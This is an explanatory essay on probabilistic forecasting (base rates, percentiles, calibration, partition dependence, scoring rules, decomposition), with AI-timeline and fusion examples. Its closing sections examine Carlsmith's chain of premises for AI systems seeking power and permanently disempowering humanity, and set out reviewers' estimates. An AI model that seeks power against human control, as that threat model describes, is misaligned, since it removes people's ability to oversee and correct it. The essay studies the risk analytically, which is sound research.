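The forecaster has raised the odds of arrival by the end of 2028 from a starting point of 2:71 to 1:4, a factor of almost nine. To justify that, the forecaster needs evidence that is about nine times as likely to appear if the capability will arrive by then as if it won't.

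The speed of recent AI progress is the obvious candidate for such evidence. In April 2026, AI could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability, and the institute's experts expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Reasonable people could disagree about whether progress like that is nine-to-one evidence that a system able to do every computer job will arrive within two years.

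They might do better to argue about the reference class. If the count starts after 2012, the year a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, there are only 14 failures. Laplace's rule then gives 2/17, or 12%, for 2027–28, and the evidence has to multiply the odds by less than two. Most of their disagreement about recent evidence could really be about which year to start counting from.

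### Percentiles

A distribution is easier to check if the forecaster also states it as dates. The 10th percentile is the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened, and the 50th (the median) and 90th work the same way. The forecaster should estimate the 10th and 90th first, because starting with the median tends to anchor the other two too close to it.

To find the 10th percentile, the forecaster can imagine two tickets. One pays $100 if the capability arrives by a certain date, and the other pays $100 if the forecaster, without looking, draws the only red ball from a bag of ten. The 10th percentile is the date at which the two tickets seem equally good. In the example, that date is the end of 2027, if the 20% for 2027–28 is spread evenly over the two years. The median is the end of 2032, and the 90th percentile is the end of 2100.

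The most likely years are 2027 and 2028, with 10% each, so the mode falls about five years before the median. The 2029–32 row of the table has the largest share only because it covers four years, while the first row covers two.

### How wide the range should be

If a forecaster is calibrated, the true value falls between their 10th and 90th percentiles 80% of the time. Experts rarely manage this. In April 2020, 140 British experts predicted four numbers about the Covid-19 pandemic and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. On average, their ranges contained 1.8 of the four answers, while calibrated ranges would have contained three.

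Energy technology is a closer comparison to the arrival of a new capability. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts that started from various past years with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts covered six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

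Some of the forecasts came from surveys of experts, and the others from four simple models that extend past trends. Models based on Wright's law assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and those based on Moore's law assume that it falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the real cost nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

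Both methods also tended to underestimate how far costs would fall. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that costs fell further than the medians had implied for five of the six technologies. The forecasters therefore needed to shift their ranges lower as well as widen them. The researchers warn against concluding that models always beat experts. No forecast covered more than ten years, some experts' ranges included the actual cost, and the six technologies are related. If the same climate policies made several of them cheaper, the five misses count as fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

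Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* compares wind power costs in 2019–20 with experts' forecasts from a 2015 survey. The actual costs were below even the experts' "low cost" figures, to which they had given a 10% chance. By contrast, Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. A forecaster who learned only from wind power would extend the range for nuclear costs downward when it needed to extend upward.

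Farmer and Lafond used the records of 53 technologies to estimate how fast errors grow with distance. In the simplest version of their approach, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a steady trend, plus a random shock each year. A forecaster who estimates the trend from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead then has two sources of error. The shocks still to come contribute τ to the variance of the error, and the error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year that the forecaster extends it, contributes τ²/m:

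variance of the error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of one year's shock. With 20 years of data, the typical forecast error is about 1.02σ one year ahead, 3.9σ ten years ahead and 6.3σ twenty years ahead. At twenty years, half of the variance comes from not knowing the trend. A forecaster who gives almost the same range for 2028 and 2046 has probably left out uncertainty about the trend.

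Telling people to be less confident doesn't seem to be enough. Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023), in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision*, tried several ways to widen ranges that were too narrow. Asking people to consider hypothetical bets, or ways things could have gone differently, did little once they had made a first estimate. It worked better to multiply the width of the range by some factor and have people estimate the whole distribution again within the wider limits. The imaginary tickets are therefore a good way to find a percentile, but they don't work well for correcting an estimate someone has already made.

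In the example, the 10th percentile is only a year away, so the forecaster has almost no room to move it earlier. The late end deserves more thought, because the forecaster has left just 10% for everything that could keep AI out of some computer job until 2100, including war, regulation and an obstacle nobody has yet identified. That 10% also has to cover the chance that the question loses its meaning.

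### Mixing two theories

A forecaster may be torn between two theories of how the world works, and each may imply quite different dates. Suppose that on one theory present AI methods are sufficient and need only more computing power and engineering, while on the other AI still lacks an idea that nobody has had. It is easier to write a distribution for each theory than to guess at a compromise. The forecaster then multiplies each distribution by the probability of its theory and adds the results. With a 50% probability for each theory, the example comes out as before:

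| Arrival of the capability | If present methods suffice | If a new idea is needed | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| 2029–32 | 48% | 12% | 30% |
| 2033–45 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 2046–2100 | 2% | 28% | 15% |
| After 2100, never or ill-defined | 2% | 18% | 10% |

Averaging the dates instead is a mistake. The median is the end of 2029 on the first theory and the autumn of 2044 on the second, so their average is in 2037. The median of the mixture is the end of 2032, because the first theory puts so much probability into a few early years.

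The table also shows how the forecast should change as time passes. Suppose that 2028 ends and the capability has not arrived. The chance of this was 62% under the first theory and 98% under the second, so the probability of the first theory falls from 50% to 0.31/(0.31 + 0.49), or 39%. The forecaster removes the top row and scales the rest back up to 100%, which moves the median to early 2038. That is more than five years later than the original median, although only two years have passed and the forecaster has followed the original table exactly. A forecast with a long late tail should move later if the early years pass without the event, so forecasters whose dates keep receding don't always deserve the ridicule they tend to get, though some do.

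### How the list pulls people towards equal shares

The probabilities may still depend partly on which outcomes are listed. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities tend to be too close to an equal split among the outcomes they are shown, a bias called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start by giving each of n outcomes a probability of 1/n, the "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know.

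Even members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise this kind of estimation professionally, showed the bias when they estimated how many members the society would have in five years. One group saw four ranges up to 1,000 and one above, while the other saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) report in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* that the median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

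MBA students trained in probability did a similar exercise for two stock indexes, the Nasdaq, which they knew fairly well, and the Jakarta index, which most knew nothing about. They estimated the chance that each index would end the year at 4,000 or below. Both lists had four ranges. One list covered that outcome with a single range, and the other split it into three.

A simple formula can describe the pull. If a person gives a weight w to equal shares and the rest to what they believe, then

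stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (share of the list)

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) uses a model of this form. With answers from two lists, dividing the change in the answer by the change in the share of the list gives a rough estimate of w. For the decision analysts, the share rose by 60 percentage points, from one-fifth to four-fifths, and the answer rose by 15, so the estimate is 15/60, or 25%. The last column of the table gives this estimate for each question.

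| Question | Answer when the outcome is one range | Answer when it is split into several | Estimated weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has over 1,000 members (decision analysts) | 12% | 27% | 25% |
| Nasdaq ends the year at 4,000 or below (MBA students) | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Jakarta index ends the year at 4,000 or below (MBA students) | 25% | 75% | 100% |

For the Jakarta index, the typical student gave every range 25%. People who know more about a subject are less drawn to equal probabilities, so this tendency should worry forecasters of transformative technology more than experts in established fields. On some of these forecasters' questions, everybody knows almost as little as the students who had never followed the Jakarta index knew about it.

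Fox and Clemen asked people for the chance that a school other than Wharton would be the next to top *Business Week*'s ranking of business schools. Describing that outcome as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" did not raise its probability. The total rose only when people had to give each school its own number. So the pull doesn't depend on a list making people think of new possibilities, which is how support theory would explain it. It is fairly safe to describe an outcome in detail, but splitting it into several rows is likely to increase its share.

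The wording of a question can suggest a list of outcomes. Students at the University of Chicago gave a median of 30% when asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. They gave 15%, close to one in seven, when asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording suggests two outcomes (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

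Ding and Feldman repeated several studies from the paper behind this finding with 603 Americans, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. Most of the results replicated, but with weaker effects. One exception was a study of choices in which 23% of people originally took a risky bet when its wording suggested two outcomes, compared with 11% when it suggested more. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for this difference. The evidence that lists distort stated probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that they change what people do.

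The same pull appears in the prices of prediction markets, where traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, even though traders lose money on bad probabilities. Sonnemann and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found it in a laboratory experiment and in another experiment that ran for several weeks on basketball and World Cup football. They also found signs of it in existing markets on horse races and economic statistics.

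The most practical remedy is to estimate the same quantity with two different lists. In the example, two of the five rows fall before the end of 2032, so equal shares would give 40% to arrival by then. A second list could be 2027, 2028, 2029–30, 2031–32 and "later or never". Four of its five rows fall before the end of 2032, so equal shares would give 80%. If the forecaster gives arrival by the end of 2032 a probability of 50% with the first list and 60% with the second, the formula gives a weight of 10/40, or 25%, on equal shares, and an underlying belief of about 53%. A forecaster who gets 50% both times can be more confident that the number reflects a belief about AI.

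Another remedy is to replace the list with a series of yes-or-no questions: has it arrived by the end of 2028, by the end of 2032, and so on. Each question has two answers, so equal shares pull every estimate towards 50%. This adds the same term, w × 50%, to each estimate, and the term cancels when the forecaster subtracts one estimate from another. With w at 20%, beliefs of 20% and 50% for the first two dates become answers of 26% and 50%. The difference between them is 24 points, a fifth less than the true 30. The probabilities of all periods between two of the dates shrink in the same proportion, so their order stays correct. Clemen and Ulu explore this property, which they call interior additivity, as a way to reduce partition dependence.

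No layout removes the problem completely. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) found that anchoring persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, and recommends statistical corrections afterwards.

### Grading the forecast

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns a distribution into a grade. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each outcome on the list, take the probability, subtract 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The Brier score is the sum. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that gave 100% to something that didn't happen. If the capability arrives in 2033–45, the example scores

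0.2² + 0.3² + (0.25 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.725

The logarithmic score uses only the probability assigned to the outcome that happened. It is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which here is −ln(0.25), or 1.39, and a lower score is again better.

Suppose a second forecaster is much more confident, with 90% on 2027–28 and 2.5% on each of the other four outcomes. The table gives both forecasters' scores for every possible result.

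| What happens | Brier, spread-out forecast | Brier, confident forecast | Logarithmic, spread-out forecast | Logarithmic, confident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 0.825 | 0.0125 | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| 2029–32 | 0.625 | 1.76 | 1.20 | 3.69 |
| 2033–45 | 0.725 | 1.76 | 1.39 | 3.69 |
| 2046–2100 | 0.925 | 1.76 | 1.90 | 3.69 |
| After 2100, never or ill-defined | 1.025 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 3.69 |

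The confident forecaster scores far better if the capability arrives by the end of 2028 and far worse otherwise. If the other outcomes keep the same proportions as in the spread-out forecast, the confident forecast has the better expected Brier score only if the real chance of arrival in 2027–28 is above about 55%, and one result can't show what that chance was.

If the capability arrives in 2027–28, the spread-out forecast scores 0.825, slightly worse than the 0.8 that someone who knew nothing would score, whatever happened, by giving each outcome 20%. Both forecasts gave that period 20%, but the spread-out one loses a little more because it put 30% on the period after it.

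Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score this is easy to show. If a forecaster believes the probabilities p and reports r, the score they should expect is

1 − Σp² + Σ(r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The spread-out forecaster expects a score of 0.775 for an honest report and 1.41 for copying the confident forecaster's. Other rules that seem just as natural can reward dishonest reports. If a tournament paid forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the spread-out forecaster would do best by putting 100% on 2029–32, the row with the highest probability, and leaving out the probability they give to other outcomes.

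The logarithmic and Brier rules differ most in how they treat outcomes that a forecaster had almost ruled out. If an outcome given 0% happens, the logarithmic score is infinite, and no later success can bring the average back down. The Brier score can't exceed 2, so it hardly distinguishes a forecaster who gave the actual outcome 1% from one who gave it 0.01%. For questions where the rare outcomes matter most, the logarithmic rule gives forecasters a stronger reason to think carefully about the catch-all's probability.

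### Giving credit for near misses

Neither rule accounts for the order of the dates. Suppose a third forecaster puts 90% on 2046–2100 and 2.5% on each of the other outcomes, and the capability arrives in 2029. The confident forecaster was a year or two early and the third was at least 17 years late, but both get a Brier score of 1.76 and a logarithmic score of 3.69.

The ranked probability score fixes this by grading the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the event has happened by the end of 2028, 2032, 2045 and 2100. With arrival in 2029, the right answers are no, yes, yes and yes. The confident forecaster's probabilities for "yes" are 90%, 92.5%, 95% and 97.5%, so the score is

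0.9² + (0.925 − 1)² + (0.95 − 1)² + (0.975 − 1)² = 0.82

The third forecaster's probabilities are 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 97.5%, for a score of 1.76. The confident forecaster got one question badly wrong and the third forecaster got two. The rule is still proper, because it adds up squared errors on yes-or-no questions.

The ranked probability score treats the gap between 2028 and 2029 as equal to the gap between 2045 and 2046, because each crosses one boundary, and it ignores differences within a row. A continuous version uses every possible date as a boundary. If someone names one date with complete certainty, their score under this version is the number of years by which they are wrong. The ill-defined part of the catch-all can't be placed in chronological order, so the organiser has to decide beforehand what to do if the economists can't agree.

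Grading by boundaries also lets us start comparing long forecasts well before 2100, because some questions resolve early. If 2028 ends without the capability, the spread-out forecaster scores 0.04 on the first question and the confident forecaster scores 0.81.

For questions that will never have an answer organisers can use, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes grading forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In one study, forecasters randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group. The study had to use questions with known answers so that accuracy could be measured. Shared mistakes are a serious worry when forecasting a technology without precedent, and the method offers little protection against them, because anyone who sees such a mistake will score better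 by predicting it than by correcting it.

### When a date comes with a condition

Forecasters often report a single date, which may depend on a condition that people omit when they repeat the date. For example, the June 2026 report on the AI panel gives headline dates for AGI of 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an exceptional record in tournaments. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. In each group, the median probability that it will was 80%.

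The experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, all on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8, the estimated chance that it does, removes the assumption and gives 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional median, where the chance reaches 50%, is then about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058. That is seven or eight years later than the conditional median, though the calculation is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. For the superforecasters, the chance of arrival by 2047 falls to about 40%, so their unconditional median must be later than 2047.

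The same condition, arrival by 2100, would make little difference to the illustrative forecast, which already gives it a 90% chance. The median would move only from the end of 2032 to the spring of 2032. A condition shifts the median most when probability is spread thinly around the median, as it is in the experts' forecasts. The experts' dates are also decades later than those in the illustrative forecast.

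The survey's dates have a second condition, which is easier to overlook. They forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If the panel is slow to agree, that date will be later than AGI's actual arrival.

In the same survey, the panel spread probability over levels of impact instead of dates. It used statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. For AI's impact by 2040, experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The institute correctly reports that level 8, the "technology of the century", received more probability than any other single level. But levels 9 and 10 together also received 35%, so experts thought an impact on the scale of agriculture or greater was as likely as one on the scale of electricity.

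That 35% seems at first to conflict with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may arise because the impact figures are averages, which a few high answers can raise, while the AGI figures come from medians. The experts may also believe that AI could change the world as much as agriculture did even if it still failed the survey's test in a few occupations.

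## How to build a forecast from several uncertain steps

The forecaster who estimated when AI could do any computer job made a single estimate for the whole event. The alternative is decomposition: splitting a forecast into parts, estimating each part and combining the estimates. A forecaster can then use different evidence, or ask a different expert, for each part. But small errors in the parts can add up to a large error in the answer, and people have argued for a decade about whether decomposition makes surprising events look less likely than they are.

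### Multiplying the steps

When several things must all happen, the chain rule gives the probability that they do. For three events it is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The fusion story has five main steps: a pilot plant sells electricity, governments promise to buy the output of later plants, banks lend, the cost of a plant halves, and poorer countries start to order. Suppose an optimist gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The optimist should therefore think the whole story is about twice as likely to fail as to come true, even though they expect each step to succeed if the earlier ones do.

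The chain rule is always correct, but people often put the wrong numbers into it, because they estimate each step by itself and forget the words "given A and B". Suppose the reactor design will turn out to be either simple or temperamental, and both are equally likely. With a simple design, every step has a 95% chance. With a temperamental one, every step has a 65% chance. Each step taken alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all five is now

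0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ = 0.3869 + 0.0580 = 0.4449

That is 44%, not 33%, because each success is evidence that the design is simple. After four successes, the probability of a simple design has risen from 50% to 82%, so the fifth step has a 90% chance of succeeding. The correct numbers to multiply are about 80%, 83%, 85%, 88% and 90%. The gap grows with the length of the chain. For twenty such steps, multiplying 80% by itself gives about 1%, while the correct answer is 18%.

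If five steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed can be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how their failures are related. It is 80% if the steps can only fail together, and zero if no two can ever fail together. In the second case, the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%, so one step always fails. Real steps rarely come near that extreme, but success at one step can make another less likely. For example, a pilot plant that makes money without help might persuade governments that fusion doesn't need a purchase guarantee.

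### Simulation

Many unknowns are quantities, such as dates and growth rates, rather than yes-or-no events. Forecasters usually combine these by simulation. A computer draws a value for each unknown from its distribution, runs the model with those values and records the answer. It repeats this thousands of times, and the recorded answers form the forecast.

Suppose the first fusion plant supplies 0.001% of the world's electricity and fusion's share then doubles at a steady rate. Reaching 1% means multiplying the share by 1,000, which takes about ten doublings, so the model is

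year fusion reaches 1% = year the pilot plant starts + 10 × doubling time

The forecaster thinks that the plant is equally likely to start in 2032, 2036, 2042 or 2052, and that the doubling time is equally likely to be 1.5, 2, 3 or 5 years. One run might draw 2036 and 3 years, which gives 2066. The table lists every possible result.

| Pilot plant starts | Doubles every 1.5 years | Every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 5 years |
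|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 2047 | 2052 | 2062 | 2082 |
| 2036 | 2051 | 2056 | 2066 | 2086 |
| 2042 | 2057 | 2062 | 2072 | 2092 |
| 2052 | 2067 | 2072 | 2082 | 2102 |

Over many runs, each of the sixteen results comes up about equally often. Three of them fall before the end of 2055, so the chance of reaching 1% by then is 19%, and the median is about 2066. A model this small can be worked out by hand, but ten unknowns with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations. A simulation can sample 10,000 of those and estimate a 20% probability to within about one percentage point. More runs would reduce this sampling error, but they wouldn't correct for wrong doubling times.

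Drawing the two values separately also assumes that they are unrelated, but a simple reactor design would probably bring both an early pilot plant and fast growth. If the two were perfectly correlated, the only possible results would be 2047, 2056, 2072 and 2102. The chance of arrival by 2050 would rise from one in sixteen to one in four, and so would the chance of arrival after 2100. Treating related unknowns as separate tends to make ranges too narrow, which is already the usual fault of expert forecasts.

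### The Uncertain Future

In 2009, hardly anyone forecast AI this way. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues complained in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009) that the best-known futurists each focused on one scenario, when there were enough unknowns to call for a great many. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, for example, gave dates for the development of AI but no probabilities. Other writers were just as confident of different futures. Rayhawk and colleagues cited Tversky and Kahneman's work on the conjunction fallacy as evidence that even someone who tried to consider several scenarios would probably trust the most easily pictured one too much. They thought policymakers therefore neglected the catch-all category, "everything else".

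The Uncertain Future, a web application, was designed to avoid relying on trend lines, which can break when conditions change. It split the question of when human-level AI would arrive into fairly independent parts, and users drew a separate probability distribution for each. One covered how long computing power would keep growing at the pace of Moore's law, here meaning a doubling every couple of years. Another covered how much computation it would take to model a human brain. Users also had to consider the possibility of a nuclear war or other major disruption, and the possibility that people would enhance human intelligence and so speed up science. Someone thinking only about computers might never have considered these last two.

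The Uncertain Future joined the parts with a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows run from each unknown to the unknowns it affects. The forecaster gives probabilities for each unknown conditional only on those with arrows pointing to it. The chain rule still applies, but without the irrelevant conditions. Covering every combination of five yes-or-no events normally takes 31 probabilities: one for the first event, two for the second (one if the first happened and one if it didn't), then four, eight and sixteen. If each event depends only on the one before it, nine are enough. The application used a continuous-time version, in which an unknown can change at any moment and affect how quickly others change. For example, a nuclear war could slow the growth of computing from the day the war began.

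Rayhawk and colleagues report that for many users the mainline "turns out to have only a minority of their total probability", though they don't say how many. This can happen because the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives 60% to a favourite range on each of three independent questions gives only 0.6³, or about 22%, to being right on all three.

They also hoped to make disagreements easier to settle. A user who knew nothing about nuclear risk could adopt the consensus from a list of experts' estimates beside the entry box. Two users who predicted different dates for AI could compare their entries to see whether they disagreed about brains, computers or wars.

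Futures research already had two methods similar to this one. In cross-impact analysis, experts judge how much each event on a list would raise or lower the probability of the others. Trend-impact analysis extends a historical curve into a "surprise-free" future and then adjusts it for events that could disturb the trend. Rayhawk and colleagues argued that a Bayes net could do what both methods did and was easier to extend. But their own model was an early trial with many simplifications, and they had fixed its arrows in advance, so users could change the numbers but could not add causes that the designers had left out. The paper doesn't test whether the model improved anyone's forecasts.

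### Six premises about AI

*The Uncertain Future* combined distributions, but a forecaster can also write an argument as a chain of yes-or-no steps. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for the risk that people will lose control of AI systems and that those systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each percentage in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

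| Premise | Probability | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
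| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. The second premise could be false if collections of specialised systems could do most jobs well enough. On the third, training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many problems, but competition could tempt developers to release systems they don't understand. Carlsmith gives the fifth only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the end of human control.

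The 5% total is much less certain than the arithmetic behind it. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. Using low probabilities for every premise gave about 1%, and using high ones gave about 40%. Simulation narrowed this range a little, as drawing each probability separately tends to do, but it missed some of the correlations. The 5% also excludes scenarios in which the same catastrophe happens even though one of the premises is false, such as a laboratory building the system out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for those.

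In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The revised report keeps the original figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell which of his probabilities changed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, from a "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party's convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

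In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate an error that can push the probability of almost any conclusion towards zero. A forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. Yudkowsky thinks forecasters make three mistakes. They don't properly imagine that the earlier stages have already happened when estimating later ones. They leave out other routes to the outcome. They also avoid very high probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence, so each added stage lowers the total whether or not it is a real obstacle, and someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

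Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low, because unlikely things happen. Better evidence comes from late March 2016, when he had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave him about 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. That could mean an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, figures that would have sounded reckless the summer before. The last stage also turned out to be unnecessary, because Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention.

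A shared cause can account for most of this. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 15% chance that Republican voters really wanted Trump. If they did, he had a 90% chance of passing each stage, and if they didn't, he had a 40% chance. His chance of passing the first stage was then 47.5%, close to Silver's figure. But his chance of passing all six was 8%, about five times what Silver's method gives, and once he had passed four, his chance of passing the other two was 69%. These numbers are made up to fit, but they show that a forecaster could have agreed with Silver about the first stage and still anticipated what happened in March.

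Silver later reached a similar figure, writing in a review of the mistake that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate" (quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky*, 2016). Six equally likely stages give 12.5% if each has a 71% chance. Raising every stage from 50% to 71% doesn't feel like a drastic change, but it multiplies the final probability by eight.

### Did the six premises make the risk look too small?

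Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky on AI risk, made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will put each near 50% and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, gave about 5%, as his six-step version had. Soares noted that 5% falls between 1.6% and 12.5%, and suspected that the format had produced it.

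The agreement between Carlsmith's two versions doesn't answer this, because Carlsmith had deliberately kept them consistent. It is more informative to see what other people did with the same six premises. The table includes Soares, the forecaster Eli Lifland, whose numbers appear in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and a group of superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment. Their figures are from May 2023, and Carlsmith reported them in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

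| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
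| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 69% |

In several cases, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave a lower number than estimating the whole question directly. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times the product of their probabilities for the premises. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six, and thought both were too low. Another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his probabilities for the premises implied 0.4%, though he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". Garfinkel thought the long chain might have biased the answer downwards, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to this.

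This is decent evidence that the format lowers people's answers, but it doesn't show which answers are better. Garfinkel's couple of percent might have been the mistake, and finding such mistakes is much of the reason for multiplying. The superforecasters' gap is also hard to interpret, because the product of several medians can differ from the median of everyone's own product.

However, the format can't explain most of the disagreement in the table. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their overall estimate is lower because they gave the fifth premise 5%, which is too low to be the result of trying to sound moderate. Trying to sound moderate can't explain the philosopher David Thorstad's overall estimate either, which was 0.00002% according to a comment on the reviews. Six premises at 50% each would give about 1.6%, so he must have put at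 least one well below 50%.

Thorstad (2026) has since explained one source of the doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so tend to seek it. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that none of its leading defences establishes one. Carlsmith's chain has no separate premise for instrumental convergence, so a reader who doubts it has to lower the probability of the third or fourth premise, and other readers can't tell why from the number alone.

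Shared causes alone can't explain why Carlsmith's estimate is 5% and Soares's is 77%. Suppose Carlsmith made the mistake Soares suspects and judged each premise by itself, when the third, fourth and fifth all depend on how competently governments and companies respond to danger. If they respond badly, those three premises have chances of 60%, 85% and 65%. If they respond well, the chances are 20%, 45% and 15%. With both equally likely, the averages are still Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40%, but the chance that all six premises are true rises from 5% to 8.5%. However closely the premises are related, under the conjunction rule the chance of all six can't exceed 40%, Carlsmith's lowest figure for any of them. Soares therefore needs different beliefs about AI to reach 77%, and says much the same in the review, most of which is about those beliefs.

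### Turning the question round

A chain also favors the outcome that follows if any one step fails. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares shows how to write the reverse. Suppose humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take the danger seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, compared with about 95% from Carlsmith's chain.

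Those aren't Soares's real estimates, and the reversed chain has the same flaws as the original. Humanity might survive with only ten years to prepare, for example, if the problem were very easy. But a forecaster who finds both chains plausible learns that at least one set of moderate-sounding numbers is badly wrong, which neither chain would show alone.

Humanity is safe from disempowerment by AI only if nobody, anywhere, releases a system that can do it. If ten developers each had an independent 20% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Lifland also argues that readers asked about this risk tend to imagine one system or a few and judge how dangerous those would be. Lifland suggests that forecasters describe the stable, safe situation they hope to reach and estimate the chance of getting there.

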